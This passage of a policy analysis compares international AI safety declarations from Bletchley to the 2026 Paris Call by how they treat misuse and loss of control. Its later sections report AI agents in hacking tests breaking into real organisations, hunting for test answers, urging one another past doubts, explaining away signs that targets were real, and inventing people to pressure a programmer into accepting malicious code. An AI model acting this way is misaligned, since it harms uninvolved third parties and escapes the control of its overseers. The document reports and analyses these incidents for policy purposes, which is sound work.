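The diplomat has a stronger case on jobs and human autonomy, where nobody knows what to limit. Even there, governments could agree to collect better data, since Bengio and colleagues report that figures on AI use by occupation are scarce, particularly outside the United States. The Bletchley and Seoul statements contain neither clear limits nor penalties, so if a declaration needed both to be worthwhile, these statements wouldn't be worthwhile on misuse either.

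### The evidence dilemma

This kind of uncertainty appears throughout the report. AI systems change within months, while studies of their effects often take longer. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or even harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

For example, the text of the first edition was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done far better than any earlier model on several difficult tests. Bengio added a note calling one of these results a breakthrough that many experts, "including myself", had recently thought out of reach. He wrote that readers should bear in mind that AI had improved since the experts assessed the risks.

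The dilemma is much worse for some risks than for others. Criminals have already used cloned voices to steal money, and lawyers have submitted briefs that cite precedents invented by AI. Nobody has reliable totals, but governments can learn from these cases, try a rule and correct it if it fails. Waiting a year would harm more people, but the problem could usually still be fixed.

Conclusive evidence is harder to get for biological weapons and loss of control. Researchers cannot ethically run a full test of whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, so they study harmless substitutes and parts of the process. Before 2026, the evidence on loss of control came mainly from laboratory experiments and theory. For both risks, the first conclusive evidence could be the catastrophe itself, so waiting for it is a bad plan. But a government that acts on weaker evidence may spend heavily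 to prevent something that would never have happened.

Systemic risks lie somewhere in between. Evidence of AI's effects on jobs arrives gradually, through employment statistics, and a government can usually still change its policies. By then, though, some young people may have lost several years at the start of their careers. There is less evidence about AI's effects on people's autonomy because few researchers have followed users of AI systems for long.

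The quality of the evidence therefore does not depend on the category. Voice-cloning fraud and biological weapons are both malicious use, but the evidence on biological weapons is more like the evidence on loss of control. Acting on misuse now and waiting for more evidence on malfunctions would be wrong for both categories. It makes more sense to start with measures that are easy to reverse and that produce evidence, such as incident reporting, and to be more willing to act early where a mistake could be permanent.

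The dilemma also influenced which risks the second edition of the International AI Safety Report covers. It focuses on emerging risks because scientific understanding of them is weakest. A risk's inclusion is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, and the report warns that inclusion does not mean a risk is likely or severe.

### A finding about the models of 2025

The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025. Its finding that "current systems lack the capabilities" for loss of control applies to the models of that year, so later quotations should include the date.

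One reason for the finding was that agents could not work alone for long. In software tests, the best models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person two and a half hours, and less than a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks. But the length of task that models could complete had been doubling roughly every seven months. If that continued, models would succeed about half the time on ten-hour tasks in about 14 months. Bengio and colleagues expected further progress but said its timing was uncertain.

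Bengio already sounded concerned when the edition came out. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quoted him as saying that some worries had been "only theoretical until this year", when models showed early signs of deception and cheating. His language was stronger by September, after AI agents had broken out of company tests. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called the incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. Two weeks later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said the agents had acted "against instructions" and done things that would be crimes if a human did them.

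In its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that an incident that summer combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. These are essentially the three conditions in the safety report, and Bengio stressed that they had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

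This does not quite mean that the February finding was wrong, because the two texts define loss of control differently. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines it as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The safety report requires that there be no clear way to regain control, and people did stop the agents in this case. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

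## Declarations with the widest membership: Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026 and the United Nations

Bengio and the UN's scientists could write about misuse and loss of control without government approval of the wording, but a declaration needs the consent of everyone who signs it. The number of signatories has grown since 28 countries met at Bletchley Park. In February 2025, 58 states joined a summit statement in Paris, and a year later 89 joined one in New Delhi. Neither text mentions biology or contains the words "misuse", "control" or "cyber".

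A 2024 resolution of the UN General Assembly names both accidents and malicious actors, and it had even wider support than the Paris and New Delhi declarations. Governments can usually say less when more of them have to agree, but that alone doesn't explain why they said less in Paris and New Delhi.

### The General Assembly's "improper or malicious" use

On 21 March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, the UN General Assembly adopted a US-proposed resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote. China was not among the 55 sponsors of the 11 March draft, but it and 122 other countries eventually co-sponsored the resolution, according to DW. The resolution is non-binding and covers only non-military AI.

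The General Assembly resolution's main sentence on risk is about the "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI systems, for example without adequate safeguards or in breach of international law. Like the Bletchley Declaration, it distinguishes risks that involve bad intent from those that don't. But both of the resolution's adjectives describe human conduct, whereas the Bletchley Declaration pairs misuse by people with issues of control, which are problems in the system.

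"Improper" therefore covers several cases that fit poorly into the Bletchley categories. The clinic that takes drug doses from a general chatbot acts improperly, and so did the Uber engineers who switched off the emergency brake. An employer whose software dismisses people unfairly might also be acting improperly, even if the software works as designed.

The term "improper" does not clearly cover harm from a model whose developer acted responsibly. A company could test a model carefully and obey the law, and the model could still have a goal that nobody detected. Nobody's conduct would be improper unless any safeguard that fails counts as inadequate, in which case "inadequate" would mean little more than that harm occurred. This gap mattered less in March 2024, when AI agents could do very little without human help.

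The list of harms begins with setbacks to the UN's development goals for 2030, followed by wider digital divides, inequality, discrimination, damage to information and violations of human rights. Accidents and threats from malicious actors come last. The list does not include cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The UN General Assembly was firmer on human rights. It called on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". It also encouraged ways for users and outsiders to report misuses and incidents after a model's release. Covering misuses and incidents in the same provision is sensible, because someone who finds a hospital's records gone may not know whether a person or an AI agent is responsible.

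### What the Paris statement covers

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, whereas the UK had capped attendance at the Bletchley summit at 100. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* suggests that the larger attendance made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract investment. The governments agreed on the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which applies only to civil uses of AI.

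The Paris statement has six priorities: wider access to AI; systems that are open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; a good future for work; sustainability; and international cooperation. The word "risks" appears once, where the signatories promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". Even there, they do not distinguish deliberate disinformation from honest error. They also praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the companies' voluntary commitments, without adding to them.

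It would be wrong to say that the statement ignores harm, however. Shortly before the summit, the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had listed six systemic risks, its category for harm that needs neither a bad actor nor a fault. Most of them have a counterpart in the Paris text, usually in the form of a goal:

| Systemic risk in the January 2025 report | Counterpart in the Paris statement |
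|---|---|
| Labour markets | A network of observatories to study AI's effects on work |
| Global divide in AI research | A priority to reduce digital divides, and help for developing countries to build capacity |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | A call to avoid market concentration |
| The environment | An observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency |
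| Copyright | One mention of intellectual property rights |
| Privacy | None by name |

So the Paris signatories kept much of the category that the Bletchley Declaration lacked, and dropped the two that it had.

The omission looks like the organisers' choice and was not a last-minute compromise. The paragraph on safety is the same, word for word, in the final text, in the draft of 30 January that Transformer obtained, and in a copy circulated on 7 February by the Council of the EU, where the EU's national governments meet. According to Transformer, the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

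### Who refused to sign, and why

The Canadian government's list of signatories for the AI Action Summit (2025) has 60 entries: 58 states, including China, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs, while one copy of the statement has 73 entries because it includes organisations such as UNESCO and the company Hugging Face, and lists Estonia twice.

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement. Reuters reported that the US gave no immediate reason, and that a spokesperson for the British prime minister said the UK would only join initiatives in its national interest. A UK spokesperson told the Financial Times, in a remark that CSIS quotes, that the statement had not provided "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently addressed "harder questions around national security".

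According to CSIS, the US objected for almost the opposite reasons. It disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In his Paris speech, Vice President JD Vance warned that hasty legislation could kill AI. The two countries therefore refused for different reasons. Only the British refusal came close to a protest against weak safety language, and it concerned security, which is mostly a matter of deliberate harm. Days later, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

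Objections about safety came from outside governments. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", and Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI told Transformer that the text was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The critics' most concrete complaint was that severe-risk thresholds were missing.

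Transformer also said the text was weak on present-day harms, since it did little more on energy and jobs than set up observatories. But Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation, called the energy observatory an "important step forward". Governments would struggle to limit AI's electricity use without knowing how much it uses.

### New Delhi and "potential security aspects"

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi on 18 and 19 February, went further in the same direction. It has seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. It does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety".

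The closest thing to a warning is half a sentence under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", where the signatories note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The phrase is vague. "Security aspects" could mean attacks that people carry out with AI, such as the gang's break-in at the hospital. But the signatories also recognise "the importance of security in AI systems", which suggests they meant attacks *on* AI, such as instructions that someone hides in a website to hijack a visiting agent. Neither reading covers the agent that broke into the hospital's network unasked, although one could argue that it was not "trustworthy".

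The signatories commit to almost nothing on the other pillars either. They mostly "take note" of charters, platforms and playbooks, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in a fairly short text.

As in Paris, the hosts had settled this wording well before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that circulated on 10 February, nine days before adoption. It differs from the final version only in small corrections to the English and in its blank list of endorsers, and the line about security aspects is identical.

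The number of endorsers rose after the summit. India first announced 88, which the Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Both totals include the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund, so headlines about "88 countries" or "91 countries" are slightly wrong.

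The endorsers include China, Russia, Iran, Israel, Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom. The last two had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, which contained more about safety. The US delegation endorsed the declaration while rejecting global governance of AI at the same summit.

The American position is consistent. The New Delhi text has none of the Paris references to diversity, names no UN process, and promises respect for "national sovereignty", so a government that opposes international rules can sign it comfortably. The British signature is harder to explain, because the UK's complaint about national security applies at least as well to a declaration that addresses it only with the phrase "potential security aspects". The UK may have decided that a text with so little content was not worth a second dispute.

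### China's own classification

A country can sign a text that doesn't distinguish deliberate from unintentional harm and still classify risks carefully at home. China, which signed in Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, has its own classification. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee on cybersecurity issued the first version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which divides risks into two main groups. Inherent risks, such as bias, unreliability or poisoned training data, lie in the models, data and systems themselves. Application risks arise when people use AI, and the framework sorts these by whether they affect computer networks, the physical world, people's beliefs or ethics.

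This scheme classifies risks by where they originate, not by whether anyone intended the harm. Poisoning a model's training data is deliberate, but it counts as an inherent risk. Application risks include both criminals using AI for cyberattacks or to obtain knowledge about weapons and models whose wrong decisions disrupt an energy network. The two hospital cases could easily fall into the same group.

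This way of dividing the work is practical for engineers, because a fault in the training data needs the same repair whoever put it there, but it is less useful to police.

China's framework describes loss of control more bluntly than the Bletchley Declaration does. It lists as a future risk that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The leaked Bletchley draft contained a milder version of this idea, which was dropped before the summit. China's framework came out ten months after the summit, so it doesn't show who objected, but it does make China seem less likely to have done so.

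A second version, issued in September 2025, added a third group for knock-on effects such as disruption to employment. The Chinese scheme now includes harm from systems that work as intended, much as the *International AI Safety Report* does.

### The UN's scientists

In 2025, the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel that includes people from the United States, China, Russia and Iran. The members serve in a personal capacity, and their first report represents "a broad consensus" among them, though not agreement on every point.

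The panel arranged that report by subject and not by intent, and security shares a chapter with the environment. But in the executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) separates malicious use from loss of control when it warns of possible catastrophes. Its first example is novices who use AI maliciously in areas that include cybersecurity and biotechnology. It then finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". Bengio made the same distinction in a press release from the United Nations (2026), saying that science cannot yet rule out a catastrophe, whether AI causes it "on its own or due to malicious users".

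The panel did not separate deliberate from unintentional harms among those already happening. It places fake sexual images, which people make on purpose, next to chatbots that reinforce users' false beliefs. It links such chatbots to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

The panel also gave much more attention than the Bletchley governments did to who bears the risks. By its figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving 10% for everyone else. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models and depend on systems that they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context".

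### The call from Bridgetown

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017.

On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI's risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the proposed framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that could not otherwise take part.

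Accounts differ on how much Guterres asked for. allAfrica quotes him calling on states to "begin discussions". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop the framework within a year, and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gives the same deadline in its headline. The accounts are compatible, but starting discussions does not guarantee a framework within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold states to the deadline.

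None of the listed items depends on intent, but Guterres mentioned both deliberate and unintentional dangers, citing cyberattacks and systems that behave in ways "even their developers did not always anticipate". The next day, he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines" for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

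He also asked for common terminology, as 谭 (2026) reported from the summit in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. Common terms matter because "systemic risk" already means nearly opposite things in EU law and in the *International AI Safety Report*. If a framework used the term without defining it, two countries could believe they had accepted the same duty when they had not.

According to Xinhua's summary, the summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is mainly a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of computer chips. Finland's transport ministry also emphasized sharing benefits more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, although it mentioned a Finnish and Norwegian appeal for control of frontier models too.

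### Dilution, or a nearer harm?

Critics would say that the warnings were steadily diluted. In 2023, governments warned of catastrophic harm from misuse and problems of control. In 2025 they mentioned risks to information, and in 2026 "potential security aspects". Models became much more capable over the same period, which increased the danger.

The other reading is that the broad texts describe the harm that most of their signatories actually face. In a speech published by the United Nations, Guterres said that most developing nations "find themselves left out in the cold" while a few countries and companies race ahead. He said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. The Bletchley Declaration gives much of the safety work to developers, and nearly all the leading ones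 are American or Chinese. A government that has no such company and nobody able to test models gains little from a promise that others will test them.

Countries' interests also conflict. Keeping dangerous capabilities away from criminals often means vetting users or withholding a model's weights. But countries that cannot afford to build a frontier model tend to rely on open ones, which the Paris and New Delhi signatories both encouraged. These countries have good reason to be wary of declarations that treat open release as a threat, as one of the Bletchley roundtables did.

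This second reading explains what the texts include better than what they leave out. The General Assembly had covered digital divides, accidents and malicious actors in one sentence, with no state opposed. The omitted dangers also threaten poorer countries, since a gang with an AI model may well target the hospital with the weakest defences. The texts also offer excluded countries fairly little, because a declaration that "takes note" of a voluntary charter does not give them computing power.

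Who drafted each text seems to have mattered more than how many countries backed it. The United States drafted the 2024 resolution under a government that had just made AI safety a priority. France wanted investment and India wanted wide adoption, and their declarations reflected those aims. Russia, Iran and the United States could all endorse the New Delhi declaration, but the UN's scientists, whose membership was just as broad, still agreed on a much more worrying report.

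Safety and inclusion are also not entirely opposed. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued in Bridgetown that the two are inseparable, because a state that cannot understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people. A brief that the UN panel released the day before supports her, finding that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles. If a model's refusals are weaker in one of those languages, a criminal anywhere can use that language to get around them. Local testers, whom a capacity-building programme would train, are best placed to find the weakness.

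Mottley also answered a question about an AI agent that hacks a bank in Barbados, a case that fits the Bletchley categories poorly. She agreed that the company behind the model should have to pay, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale", she said. Neither remedy requires anyone to establish first whether a person told the agent to hack the bank. A small state would still need to know which of its banks and hospitals depend on the model, and what they would use instead if access were cut off.

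## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the declarations that followed

AI agents had already broken into several real organisations when Mia Mottley took a question about an AI agent hacking a bank. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had entered other people's computer systems without permission. Governments usually classify cyberattacks as misuse, but nobody had ordered these attacks.

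Within four months, two groups of leaders issued statements on frontier AI, the UN Security Council questioned how to control it, and the European Commission began asking whether its AI law covered what had happened.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its models were responsible. The company had been testing how well they could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. To measure their full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have.

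OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account. A research model that the company never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. The agents got onto the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

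In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also got into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's customers lost nothing. The harm was much less than the hospital in the earlier examples would suffer, but agents with that much access could have done far more.

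The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Many agents had already found a passing answer, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

The hospital agent had a harmless task, whereas OpenAI had asked its models to hack, though only practice targets. Nobody chose Hugging Face as a victim, and OpenAI calls the actions "unintended". It also describes the incident as a "warning shot" that showed agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

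Some of the directions came from other agents. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". When another agent paused over a similar doubt, a third told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. If a person had sent that message, the attack would have counted as misuse under any government's definition.

### Anthropic's change of mind

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had each broken into a different organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests.

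- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
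- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real.

Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the break-in.

Anthropic at first considered these cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view, the test setup was mainly at fault, and the models did roughly what the company had asked, based on a false belief it had given them.

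Anthropic withdrew that judgment on 9 September, in an assessment that Infosecurity Magazine also covered. It had found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had also found two forms of misalignment in the models' behaviour, recklessness (a willingness to cause harm to finish a task) and biased reasoning (explaining away signs that a target was real).

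The best evidence came from replays of the Mythos 5 case, in which Anthropic restarted the model at various points and edited what the model could see to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the simulated results because those models correctly called their surroundings a simulation.

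If the setup was at fault, the company should check its network connections, but it should also train the model better if the model was at fault, because another connection will eventually be open. Anthropic now accepts both explanations, and it still thinks the incidents would not have happened in a properly sealed environment.

The reversal also shows the risk of classifying incidents from company reports. Anthropic's first reading relied heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs, and it reflected better on the models than the later reading did. The company later wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims. Automated labels aren't much safer to rely on. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, labels the Anthropic cases a "malfunction" due to misconfigured test environments,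 even though people had misconfigured those environments. The label does not represent the OECD's official view.

### A third case, in a government laboratory

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in the same weeks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

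In the most serious case, an agent invented people and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code into a public project. The programmer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but said several cases had come close to causing it.

AISI had intentionally given the agents internet access, so the incidents did not involve an escape. The institute concluded that harm can come from capable agents acting beyond their authority, as well as from people who deliberately misuse models. It cautioned that a few events in an unusual setting are limited evidence, and it could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents' reasoning treated the exercise as real.

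All of these cases came from hacking tests with safeguards switched off, and Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The tests were meant to identify misuse risks, but they caused unintended harm. Companies and governments will still have to keep running such tests because they need to know what a model could do for a criminal.

### The Call for Control

Lawmakers and officials in the United States, the EU and the UN were pressing for tighter rules by 10 September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (Helsinki Times, 2026). On 21 September, a group led by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued a short joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

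After a few lines on the promise and risks of AI, the leaders turned to the summer's events. They said they had recently seen AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access" to real systems. They didn't name the companies involved, but readers in September would have known which ones they meant.

They also named no form of misuse. The words "misuse", "cyber" and "biological" do not appear, and the nearest equivalent is a demand that people develop and use AI in line with international law. This is the only main declaration since 2023 that describes a problem of control without mentioning bad actors. Yet in the same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations that the company had disrupted in seven areas, including hacking and biological misuse.

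The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
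- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first request, for mandatory testing before deployment, does not address the incidents well. The agents broke into other systems during tests, and OpenAI never meant to deploy the model that did most of the harm, so a testing requirement would have been satisfied or would not have applied. It is also unclear who would make the testing mandatory, since the leaders addressed this request to companies and did not promise legislation.

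Shared incident reporting fits much better. Anthropic found its own cases only because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its cases, and a reporting system would make such warnings routine.

The proposed institution would depend on thresholds that governments promised in Seoul to work on but never agreed on. The leaders also referred only to thresholds of *capability*. OpenAI was testing its models because it already knew they were good at hacking, but it did not know about their propensity to attack outsiders to pass a test.

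On 21 September, the statement had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice, or another country may have signed in between, since the statement was open to new endorsements.

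The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. As of 22 September, the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed, so the signatories did not include the home governments of OpenAI, Anthropic or any of the leading Chinese developers. A promise by the signatories to regulate their own companies would not have covered most frontier models.

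### The Security Council meeting

Two days after the call, France convened a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what the invited experts told the Council.

Yoshua Bengio listed three major threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. Dario Amodei listed two, misuse and loss of control, and gave biological weapons as his example of misuse.

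Concentration of power, Bengio's third threat, doesn't fit neatly under either of the other two, so a list of only those two can miss it. A government that uses a frontier model to track down its critics causes harm deliberately, but it may be the model's lawful customer or even its developer. Google DeepMind's narrow definition of misuse excludes harm that the developer wants. A company might also gain enormous power by selling a better product than anyone else, with no misuse or malfunction.

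Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the world to make sure that no single company or country controls the power of AI, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

Amodei proposed that states begin with narrow agreements everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They could also build systems to assess what frontier models can do and to verify that others are keeping their commitments. Finally, they could adopt common standards for testing models for both misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying one another of incidents that affect global security.

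The narrow agreement is probably the easiest to reach, because most states have already renounced biological weapons. It would add little for the same reason, unless it also placed duties on AI developers or came with the verification that Amodei proposed separately. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system.

The proposed agreement would also do nothing about the incidents that prompted the meeting, which were digital and unintended, because it covers only deliberate biological harm. That doesn't make it a bad idea, since an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than a break-in at Hugging Face. But governments could sign it and announce that they had acted on AI without making incidents like the summer's any less likely.

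The experts largely agreed on incident reporting. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, and Altman asked for fast and accurate ways to report and classify incidents. The definition matters because one that required an escape or harm would have excluded the AISI case, in which nothing escaped and investigators found no harm.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, the victim of the July incident, suggested that companies should have to share full "agent traces", the records of what an agent did at each step. He also warned against fear-based narratives and language that treats AI as human. That caution is fair here, because the agents sometimes referred to themselves as a "swarm" but, as OpenAI notes, often got in one another's way.

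The governments disagreed more than the experts did. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that AI companies were right to warn that they could not be left to prevent disaster alone, and that the UK would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised countries that form technological cliques and seek "digital hegemony", and recommended open-source models.

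Both powers objected to who would govern AI, and better wording about misuse or control would not settle that objection. ABC News does not report either power denying that the risk exists.

### The Paris Call, clause by clause

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted another meeting, which about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers attended in Paris or by video. The Élysée published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published its version as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). This text is separate from the Paris summit statement of February 2025, which hardly mentioned risk.

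The signatories first promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus particularly on "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains". They listed risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment", such as loss of control, alongside misuse.

The Paris Call goes further than earlier declarations on both misuse and accidents. The Seoul ministers' test for misuse left out cyber, nuclear and radiological dangers and covered only non-state actors. The Paris Call includes all three dangers and isn't limited to non-state actors, so it could cover hackers working for a government.

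The second half fits the summer's incidents well. The Paris Call refers to "autonomy *or* misalignment", so a model does not have to be misaligned to count. It covers Anthropic's models whether they were autonomous and mistaken, as in the company's first explanation, or misaligned, as in its second. Loss of control is only one example, so an agent that hacks into a hospital also fits, even if its operator can switch it off at once.

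However, the Paris signatories mentioned "cyber" only in connection with misuse. The Bletchley Declaration, read literally, lists cybersecurity as a domain of concern for both misuse and issues of control. A company that followed the Paris wording literally could test whether its model helps criminals hack, and separately whether it resists shutdown, without ever testing how often it hacks strangers unprompted.

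The section on reporting partly closes this gap. In it, the signatories referred to "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and did not mention misuse. The Hugging Face break-in was both kinds of incident, so a company could report it before knowing who was behind it, as under the EU's code.

They also included "other material precursor signals of serious harm", and OpenAI had several. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the leaders handling an outage that the agents had caused did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. Sharing such signals could give weeks of warning, but only if someone in the company recognises them, and nobody with the authority to act at OpenAI did.

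This passage is weaker than many summaries suggest. The signatories are "committed to" information sharing in general, but on incidents they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents, and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The passage does not require any company to report anything by a particular date.

Developers' firmest commitment was to fail-safe mechanisms for stopping models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This wording addresses the weakness in the Call for Control, because the July incidents all happened before or outside public release. The commitment doesn't cover open-weight models that other people run, since these are outside the developers' control. For those models, developers only acknowledged the risk that people will remove safeguards.

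Governments recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. They also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers concerned about "systemic risks", but did not define the term.

The measures in the two autumn texts would have helped to different degrees in July:

| Measure | Where it appears | Bearing on the July incidents |
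|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Call for Control | Very little, since the agents did the harm during tests |
| Independent evaluation | Both | Some. Outside reviewers examined OpenAI's models afterwards, and Anthropic found its fourth case while preparing records for such a review |
| Sharing reports of serious incidents | Both | Useful to other companies, as Anthropic's search showed |
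| Sharing early warning signs | Paris Call | Potentially large, if staff had recognised the signs |
| Shutdown during training and internal use | Paris Call | Direct, but only once someone had noticed the problem |
| Clearer liability for large-scale damage | Paris Call | Small, because the damage was limited |

### Who signed in Paris

Reports disagree about the signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies and six countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Government of the Netherlands lists the same countries plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and the same companies except Sakana AI, a Japanese developer.

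The Dutch list is probably the better guide, as it comes from a signatory and states that all 18 signed on 9 November. The Dutch government published it on the morning of 10 November, several hours before Stanciuc's article appeared, so the three extra countries were not added to correct the article. The article may have relied on a provisional list. This does not explain what happened to Sakana AI.

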